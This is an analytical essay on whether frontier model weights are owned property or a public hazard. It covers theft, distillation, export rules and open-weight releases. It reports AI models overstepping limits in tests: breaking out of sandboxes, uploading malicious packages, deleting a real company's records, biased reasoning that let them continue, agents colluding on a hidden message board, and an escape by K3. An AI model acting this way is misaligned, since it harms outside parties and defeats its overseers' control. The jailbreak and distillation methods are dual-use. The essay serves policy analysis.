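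The episode also shows that an owner can improve its safeguards while it still controls the weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier within about two weeks, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30. A stolen copy would never receive the new classifier. The Amazon technique had also opened only a small gap, which exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. By contrast, someone who steals the weights avoids the classifiers in every area.

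Better safeguards may make theft more likely. According to rud.is, Anthropic says that weights become comparatively more attractive to steal as tighter customer checks and defences against distillation close off other routes. Anthropic also acknowledges that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it does not think such states are currently prioritising this.

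A developer could make the loss of safeguards matter less by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Removing a stolen model's refusals would not add the missing knowledge. This approach is promising for biology, since few customers need a model that can explain how to make viruses more harmful. It won't do much about hacking, because repairing software requires knowledge of how it breaks.

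### Can an owner undo a leak?

No one can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded. After a private theft, the police may seize the thief's copy in time, but the owner can't verify that no second copy exists and has to plan as if one does.

Other breaches are far easier to end. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. According to rud.is, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could no longer use the model after that because they had never had the weights.

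The objection here is that society can adapt to a leak even if it can't reverse one. Software companies can patch the flaws that a stolen model would find, and Project Glasswing gives defenders a head start. A leak would do less damage after most of the patching is done. A stolen model's advantage also shrinks as other models catch up, which the next section discusses. So secrecy is useful even if it only delays a leak by a year.

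Adaptation works less well against disease than against cyberattacks. A vendor can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, whereas a vaccine takes months at best to develop, test and give to people. The danger from leaked weights therefore lasts longer for models whose main risk is biological.

### Who suffers the harm?

If a competitor steals a model to sell a cheaper chatbot, the owner bears nearly all the loss, and outsiders may benefit from lower prices. When LLaMA leaked in 2023, hobbyists got a model to experiment with, and no mass harm is known to have followed. So the claim that most of the harm falls on outsiders is false for ordinary models.

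If a thief used stolen model weights to cause a pandemic or a wave of attacks on hospitals, most of the victims would have no connection to the AI company. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic suggests that even a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Any AI company's lost sales would be far smaller than the cost of such an event.

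Some of the harm from stolen weights would fall on their owner through lawsuits, new regulation and customers' distrust. In June, Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its two best models over a jailbreak that, by the company's account, exposed no unique capability. An actual theft followed by an attack might destroy the company. But bankruptcy limits the owner's losses without limiting the harm to everyone else.

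*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, calls for public money for security measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". It also notes that AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. Their point about incentives still follows from simple arithmetic. If an upgrade costs $50 million and prevents $20 million of expected loss to the owner and $500 million to others, a company that counts only its own losses will not buy it.

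### From harm to duty

The five premises are all factual, and facts alone don't create a duty. The argument also needs a moral principle, roughly that anyone who controls something that could help others do mass and irreversible harm must take care to keep it from them. Few people would reject this principle in general. The dispute is over whether it applies when the harm depends on two later crimes, the theft and the attack.

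A defender of the property view can rightly say that the attacker is to blame for a theft and that the owner is a victim, but the owner can share the blame. The owner created the weights, earns money from them and knows that capable people want to steal them. The people at risk can't guard the weights themselves and usually don't know where they are. An owner that leaves a known weakness open to save money has wronged those people, even though the thief has done something worse.

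The claim that owners may not waive secrecy on their own follows from the principle that only the party owed a duty can release someone from it, just as only a lender can forgive a debt. Trade secret law protects the secret for the owner's benefit, so the owner can give it up. If the owner keeps the secret for the public's sake, only the public or someone who acts for it can release the owner. That leaves open who should speak for the public and how strict the duty is.

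Critics could also say that if a file is dangerous enough to create such a duty, perhaps no company should be allowed to make it. The usual answer is that the same abilities do a lot of good. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, and defenders used it to fix flaws that criminals might have found later. These benefits justify keeping the file in careful custody only while they exceed the remaining risk, so an owner who relies on this answer has to keep that risk low.

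### Which weights are a hazard?

Most model weights would not help anyone commit mass murder. Examples include models that read X-rays or forecast electricity demand, and small language models that write advertisements. A thief could still run them without the owner's permission, and a leak would still be permanent, but the public has no special interest in keeping them secret. Treating these weights as property is enough, and their owners can decide how much protection to buy.

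Language models that can program or answer questions about virology should be judged by what their weights add to what attackers already have. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the code that had alarmed the government. Because that ability is so widespread, it is no reason to guard any one of those models, and Mythos 5 is worth guarding only for what it can do that the others can't.

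By this test, the hazard view covers only a few models at any time, mainly the strongest ones and any specialised model with unusual biological skills. A model can leave this group when rivals publish equally capable weights, or join it without any change to its own weights. Anthropic, for example, expects better software and prompting to fix some of the weaknesses that now limit Mythos 5 in biology. A company that tests its model once, finds it safe and stores the weights under ordinary security could therefore discover a year later that they are dangerous.

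## Where weights resemble dangerous materials and where they do not

People who want tighter security for weights often compare them to materials that governments already try to keep from terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares limits on AI chips to export controls on fissile material, chemical weapons and biological agents, and includes protecting weights in the same plan. The comparison is less useful where safeguards depend on a material's physical properties. Some ways of guarding uranium, for example, work because it is heavy and radioactive, so they would not work for a computer file.

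The table sets weights beside highly enriched uranium (the kind that can go into a bomb), a dangerous pathogen and a toxic chemical.

| | Enriched uranium | Pathogen | Toxic chemical | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief multiply a sample? | No | Yes, in a laboratory | No, only make a new batch | Yes, exactly and almost for free |
| Does an inventory reveal a theft? | Usually | Often not | Usually | No |
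| Can inspectors detect it in transit? | Sometimes | Hardly ever | Sometimes | Only as a large flow of data |
| Does an attack use it up? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Can the authorities make it harmless? | Yes, by diluting it | Yes, until it spreads | Yes, by burning or neutralising it | Only the copies they find |
| Does it have ordinary uses? | A few, more once diluted | Mostly research | Often many | Very many |

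### Copying and counting

Someone who steals ten kilograms of enriched uranium can get more only by stealing again or enriching it, and few states have had the means to enrich uranium on an industrial scale (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). A stolen chemical also comes in a fixed amount, though a chemist with the right ingredients can make another batch. A pathogen grows, so a thief needs only a trace of it and a laboratory. Weights are easier to copy than any of these. A five-terabyte file takes about 11 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, and the copy is exact. Stopping most uranium thefts is very useful because each successful theft yields a limited amount, but a single theft of weights could supply every criminal who has the servers to run them.

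Weights share one property with uranium that makes them easier to protect. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium, and a model needs nearly all of its weights, so a thief with a tenth of the file doesn't have a working model. If the owner lets only ten gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, stealing a five-terabyte file takes 500 days, and by then the model may be out of date.

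An inventory can reveal a theft of uranium because less metal remains. Staff weigh what they have and compare it with the records, although a large processing plant can lose amounts too small for its measurements to detect. Pathogen laboratories count racks and vials. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance*, which applies to American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, lets them decide how thorough to be. After a freezer breakdown, for instance, staff might count full racks and check only a few vials. But a thief can take a drop from a vial, put the vial back and grow more from the drop elsewhere, and the count will still be correct. Toxins don't grow, which may be why the programme's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) makes no distinction between toxin in daily use and toxin in long-term storage.

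An inventory cannot reveal that weights have been stolen, because a thief can copy the file and leave the owner's copies in place. The owner should still list its authorised copies, one for each group of servers that runs the model, because each is another place to steal from. But to detect a theft, it has to catch the act of copying, through access logs and network traffic. It also has to consider carefully who can read the file. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) describes programmes for pathogen laboratories that screen staff before they get access, monitor their behaviour and manage the workplace to reduce the risk of theft by insiders. Those methods suit weights better than an inventory does.

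### Transport, use and disposal

Inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium because both emit radiation and are dense enough to show up brightly on an X-ray image, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*. But Scientific American's *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling* warns that radiation monitors at American ports cannot reliably detect highly enriched uranium. Sensors can pick up the vapour of some toxic chemicals, but they can detect almost nothing from a sealed vial of virus.

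Weights fit on a few small drives, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted data, so customs officers have practically no chance of finding one. The owner may notice a copy leaving its network, because an outbound transfer of several terabytes is unusual, but only while the transfer is under way.

Model weights can be reused after an attack, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium and a chemical attack disperses the chemical. A gang with stolen weights can use the same file to attack two hospitals, one after the other or, with enough servers, at the same time. Pathogens are the closest dangerous material in this respect, because they multiply in their victims.

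Deleting a file of model weights is easier and more reliable than destroying a dangerous material, but it removes only one copy. When the police recover stolen uranium, the thief no longer has it, and engineers can mix it with natural uranium until it is useful only as reactor fuel. Investigators can also compare the amount of uranium recovered with the amount missing, but they have no similar check for copies of a file. Incinerators destroy many toxic chemicals, and heat or disinfectant kills pathogens, though not always on the first try. Laboratories often inactivate a pathogen so that it is no longer hazardous but is still useful for research. The American select agent programme recorded 10 incidents of incomplete inactivation from 2003 through 2015, and *High-Containment Laboratories*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress (GAO), identified 11 more.

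### Ordinary uses

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, so an inspector can test a sample to tell whether it suits a reactor or a weapon. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI has no analogue to this sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, which shows that nothing in a weights file separates a weapon from a coding assistant. Chlorine is a better comparison here, because waterworks make water safe to drink with the same gas that armies have used to kill people. Like chlorine, weights need protection while they are in use.

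*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, goes further. It argues that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a few countries could control, and that its strategic value rises gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. The second difference makes guarding weights easier, because a model is most dangerous while it is ahead of the others, whereas uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and needs guarding more or less forever.

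The commentary also points out that physics PhDs make it easier for a country to build nuclear weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. The comparison is weak because a physicist takes years to train and can work on one project at a time, while a thief can copy a model overnight and run it for a thousand people. But the point about scarce ingredients is serious, because a rival can acquire a capability without obtaining the weights.

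### How distillation works

The simplest way for a capability to spread is that another company trains an equally good model by itself. Researchers who change jobs also take ideas with them. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is the route most like theft. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer starts with its own pre-trained model, or one it has downloaded.
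2. It collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as repairing software.
3. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's intermediate reasoning if it can get that.
4. It removes bad answers, for example by running the code or asking another model to grade it.
5. It fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

In the last step, the student's error on an answer is

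L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gave to that token. If the student gave it a 10% chance, the token adds 2.3 to the error. At 90%, it adds only 0.1. The algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error, just as in ordinary training. The student's weights don't become the teacher's weights, and the two networks can even have different architectures, but the student's answers come to resemble the teacher's.

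The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that a company distilling its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations. Outsiders often get only the teacher's text outputs. Their student's quality depends partly on how many answers they collect and how much computing power they have. The student may learn to write excellent code but pick up little or none of the teacher's safety training.

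A model's intermediate reasoning is especially valuable because it contains the method as well as the result, so developers tend to hide it. Distillers try to extract it, for example by asking the teacher model to criticise and improve a piece of reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain its criteria in detail. These requests are hard to block because customers have innocent reasons to make them.

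### The evidence on distillation by Chinese companies

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said distillation lets them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

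In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' AI development. They describe a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. They advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data.

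The advisory states that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, according to Epoch AI's list of models. This mismatch doesn't disprove the wider claim, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, reaching nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.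 Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in attributing their success to copying, but only Anthropic can see its own logs.

Two of Anthropic's findings have opposite implications for the value of guarding weights. Anthropic found that models trained on a frontier model's outputs gained abilities that could help with biology or hacking even when the training examples contained little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. So a developer can't prevent the spread of dangerous abilities just by blocking questions about viruses. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

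Restrictions seem to slow distillers down. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to an older Claude model and a rival's model because their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use.

Distillation is also less useful to an attacker than theft. A distiller needs a good model to start from and enough chips to train it, ends up with an imperfect imitation, and has to start again with each new model it wants to copy. The owner can close the distiller's accounts at any point. A thief gets the whole model at once and keeps it. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that guarding the file will contain a capability permanently, but guarding can still delay the spread. The next question is how long that delay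 lasts.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models give the clearest measure, since anyone can use them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that they trailed the best closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the leading closed models from February. On a simulated attack against a whole company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A long attempt on that network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models, but $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open model.

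Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. On general ability, it found an average lag of 4 months from January to May 2026, compared with an estimate of about 3 months in October 2025. These averages may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the fairer measure, because models can do well on public questions that were in their training data.

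Past lags may also be a poor guide to the next one. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

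All these estimates start from the day a company releases its closed model. The weights exist before that, while the company tests the model or uses it privately, and a thief could take them then. If testing takes two months and open models catch up six months after release, secrecy can protect the capability for eight months.

### How much time secrecy buys

Suppose others reach the same capability T months after a model finishes training, and a thief takes the weights in month t. The thief's head start is

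head start = T − t

If T is eight months and the theft happens in month two, the thief has six months in which few others can do the same things. A theft in month seven gives the thief only one month. After month eight, the stolen file has no special value because the thief could download something equally good.

How much those six months matter depends on what defenders do with them. Say they need until month D to get ready, for example by fixing most of the software flaws that the model can find. Until then, anyone hostile who has the capability can use it against unprepared targets. Preventing the theft reduces that period of exposure by

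months of exposure avoided = min(T, D) − t

or by nothing if the result is negative. Here are four cases:

| Others catch up (T) | Theft (t) | Defenders ready (D) | Exposure with theft | Exposure without theft | Months avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months | None | 4 |
| Month 8 | Month 7 | Month 6 | None | None | 0 |
| Month 4 | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months | 2 months | 2 |
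| Month 8 | Month 2 | Month 12 | 10 months | 4 months | 6 |

In the first case, secrecy prevents all exposure, because defenders finish before anyone hostile has the capability. In the last case, it prevents the most exposure, but four dangerous months remain however well the owner guards the file. Those months are also worse in one respect, because everyone has the capability by then, not just one thief.

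The sums hold only if defenders use the time. For hacking, the obvious step is to give them the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They can also improve their backups and learn to recognise the new attacks. But a fix protects people only once it reaches their computers, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding a flaw in month three and updating everyone's browser in month nine may therefore be worse than doing both in month six.

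Defenders can benefit from open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an intrusion by OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. D may therefore be very late for hospitals, and a few months of secrecy will help them only if someone else does the repairs.

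Delay helps little when a rival is about to publish an equally good model, or when the owner keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers. It also helps less against a danger that defenders have no plan to counter. If a group needs a year of help from a model to make a biological weapon, delaying its access by six months delays the weapon by six months. That postpones any deaths, but it prevents the attack only if something else changes in the meantime, such as better screening of DNA orders or a police investigation.

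### When the model itself acts

A toxic chemical stays in its drum until somebody opens it, while a pathogen can spread without help. Neither can choose a target or write a program, but a model running with access to tools can do both. In 2026, several models did so against real organisations during tests.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same partner. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its products.

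Mythos 5 went furthest. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to get an email address. When that failed, it used a free email service to register with PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. In another test, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into third parties' accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

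Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often described their surroundings as a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

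OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face involved many more models than Anthropic's incidents, in each of which a single model worked alone and did not try to hide what it had done. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in the OpenAI case had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Anthropic's incidents differ from theft because the models' commands reached other people's computers but the weights stayed where they were. Anthropic could end each run, read the transcript afterwards and add new monitors, which it says reliably catch this behaviour. It could do none of that with a stolen copy. The dangers of theft and of a model acting on outside computers would combine if a model copied its own weights to an outside machine, where it could keep running after its developer had shut down the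 original. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the assigned exercise, so its incidents are not early cases of self-copying, but they show that a model can get past several obstacles on the open internet on its own.

Guarding the file of weights is not enough to contain the model. If outgoing data were limited to ten gigabytes a day, five terabytes of weights would take more than a year to copy out, but a malicious package of a few kilobytes could get out at once. To contain a model during a dangerous test, the developer needs to cut off every route to the internet and confirm that each one is closed. A company that skips these steps can harm outsiders even if its weights never leak.

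## Whether an owner may publish dangerous weights

The property and hazard views differ most clearly on whether an owner may publish dangerous weights. On the property view, the owner's consent is enough, and publishing can bring users, goodwill and free improvements that make up for lost sales. On the hazard view, the owner's consent is irrelevant, because publishing the weights spreads them, which the owner had a duty to stop thieves from doing.

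### Publication and theft compared

The case for treating publication like theft is that attackers with the same file and the same computers can do the same things with dangerous weights whether or not the owner agreed to let them have the file. An owner with a duty to keep the file from them therefore breaks that duty by publishing it. Similarly, a laboratory required to keep anthrax in a locked freezer may not mail samples to anyone who asks, even if it grew them itself.

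Publication is worse than theft in one respect. An intelligence service that steals weights will probably keep them to itself, but published weights are available to every intelligence service and ransomware gang at once, without the risk of a break-in.

But publication also helps people whom a theft doesn't. A hospital's security team can run published weights on its own machines, which keeps confidential records on site, and can adapt the model to its own systems. The team can also keep working when a developer's service goes down, as Fable 5 did for 18 days in June 2026, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Researchers can study the model's internals, which a service would hide from them.

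These benefits shrink if defenders can use the model through a good hosted service instead. Project Glasswing, for example, gave defenders access to Mythos Preview without giving them its weights. Only the additional benefit of having the weights counts in favour of publication, and for a dangerous model that benefit must outweigh what attackers gain from having them too.

An owner can also choose when to publish, while a thief takes the weights as soon as it can, perhaps before anyone has tested them. Before publishing, the owner can fine-tune away the model's refusals, as some users will, and measure what the model can then do. It can leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, or cancel the release if the results are bad. It can also wait until defenders have fixed most of the flaws the model can find, or until other open models can do the same things.

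All of this can make publication acceptable, but only by making the weights less dangerous or the benefits larger. The owner's consent still doesn't help justify it. So the equivalence argument succeeds against publishing weights that are still dangerous when released, unless the benefits are exceptional, but it fails against open weights in general.

### What is left to guard after publication

RAND remarks that once a model is public, there is no value in securing copies of it. Someone who stole Llama 4 from Meta, for example, would get a file that was already available to download. This point applies only to the secrecy of the published model. The company must still stop intruders from replacing the file on its download page with a malicious version, and it must still protect its unreleased models.

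Spending on secrecy therefore protects a model's weights only until the company publishes them. A company that spends $40 million a year guarding a model and publishes it after six months has paid $20 million for a six-month delay. That may be worth the money if defenders use the time. RAND concludes that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. By that reasoning, a company that says its weights are too dangerous for foreign spies to have can't consistently post them online a month later unless something has changed.

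### The marginal-risk test

In July 2024 NTIA, the agency in the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, published a report on powerful open-weight models. It judged them by their marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and other technology already make possible:

marginal risk = risk if the owner publishes − risk if it does not

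A model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if library books explain it equally well. NTIA recommended no restrictions for the time being, but wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the danger grew.

NTIA doubted that open models could easily be made safe. It warned that anyone who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version with everyone else. It saw some promise in weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release, but admitted that the government had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work. Outside research on open weights can also reveal ways to attack closed models with similar properties.

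Marginal risk is the right quantity to measure, but it is easy to misuse. A small increase in the chance of a huge loss can still matter. If a release raises the annual chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 1.1%, it adds $500 million a year in expected losses. The baseline also changes, because each published model adds to what attackers already have. Ten releases that each add a tenth of a percentage point could each be judged negligible, though together they add a full point. A regulator can guard against this by also measuring the total increase since a fixed date.

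The report came out of an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. No single test has replaced it. CAISI still compares open models with closed ones, but its assessments don't decide whether a developer may publish. It found, for example, that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities in June 2026 were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December.

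The Trump administration has since started a voluntary safety review for AI models, but little about it is public. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, it leaves out the models for which early testing matters most, since the developer of a closed model can still correct a mistake after release.

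In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four standards for testing open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposed tiered release, in which a developer would have to demonstrate safety before releasing a model more openly. This would put the burden of proof on the owner, which seems right because nobody can reverse the release of weights.

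### The export rule that exempted published weights

The United States came close to controlling weights by law in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, created a category, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced closed models. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that the category covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Weights freely available to the public were exempt, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

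The threshold could also rise. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule did not cover any model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would no longer cover a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. By that description, a Chinese company could loosen the controls on American weights by publishing a large enough model.

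The exemption looks inconsistent because an American company generally needed a licence to send its best weights to one foreign customer but could publish the same weights to the whole world without one. If the concern was that a hostile state might obtain the weights, publication made that more likely than a single export did.

The exemption is easy to defend for weights that were already public, because a licence requirement can't keep a file from people who have it. The threshold rises on the same reasoning, that a closed model isn't worth controlling once attackers can download a comparable one. However, the threshold is based on training computation, which is a crude measure of what a model can do.

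The exemption is harder to defend for weights that an owner had yet to publish. The best defence is that it probably freed no existing model that the rule would otherwise have covered. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the biggest open models of the day, had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the threshold. Export law has also long exempted published information, partly out of concern for free speech. The exemption was therefore defensible as a judgement about the open models of January 2025, but not as a principle, because it would have applied equally to a company that published the most dangerous model in the world.

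On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, calling the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But a year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the department had not taken the formal steps needed to rescind the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

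GAO can't force anyone to enforce the rule, and no replacement had appeared by June 5, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another firm, Pillsbury, advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case. The control on closed weights thus formally remained in place, along with the exemption for published ones.

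### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service and promised to publish the weights within days. Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available. The weights followed on July 27. There are 2.8 trillion of them, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The model fits on two of the eight-chip servers described earlier, at an assumed rent of about $35,000 a month. Most people don't need to rent servers to use K3, because seven companies were soon selling access to it.

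UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before K3's weights came out. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

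K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, but ordinary users can't. The best closed models are more capable than K3, but attackers can't use them freely, so the fairer baseline for K3's marginal risk is GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, though not by enough to make it a reliable attacker. The simulated network also had no active defenders. On this evidence, publishing K3 added some risk of hacking but probably not a risk of mass harm. The assessment did not cover biology, where a mistake could do more harm.

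Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* (2026) that most ideas about AI safety assume a small number of companies that can filter requests and check their customers. Once a strong model's weights are public, no company has that control. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that K3 got out of a test environment in August, though it did not try to hack anything. Moonshot can't add a monitor to the copies of K3 that other people run.

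American officials objected to K3 mainly on property grounds. They accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which Moonshot denies, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to TechRadar. This complaint depends on whether Moonshot took something from Anthropic, and it would apply even if K3 were harmless. A complaint about hazard would depend instead on how dangerous K3 is, which would be the same if Moonshot had developed every part of it honestly.

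Moonshot also keeps a commercial claim on the weights it published. Willison notes that K3's licence requires companies that sell the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The licence may bring in money from cloud companies, but it won't stop criminals from misusing the weights.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

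K3 came out amid reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia and Meta but not OpenAI, Google, or Anthropic (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). By August 2, the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

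The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, let customers keep control of their data and help them avoid being locked in to one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights after publishing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They don't ask for every model to be open, and they allow for "frontier-scale capability" where a problem needs it.

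The signatories' most serious objection to the hazard view concerns concentrated power. They write that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, everyone else depends on them, and each company is a single point of failure. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar point in the *Wall Street Journal*, calling it dangerous to think that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*).

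This is a real drawback of secrecy, and a company that guards its weights perfectly may still abuse the power they give it. But the risk of a breach is an odd reason to publish, since publishing guarantees that the weights get out. Companies with excessive power should also be supervised from outside, which doesn't require giving the weights to criminals. Open models that are a few months behind already give customers an alternative, so most of the benefit to competition doesn't depend on publishing the few most dangerous models. That compromise will get harder to maintain if models that far behind become dangerous too.

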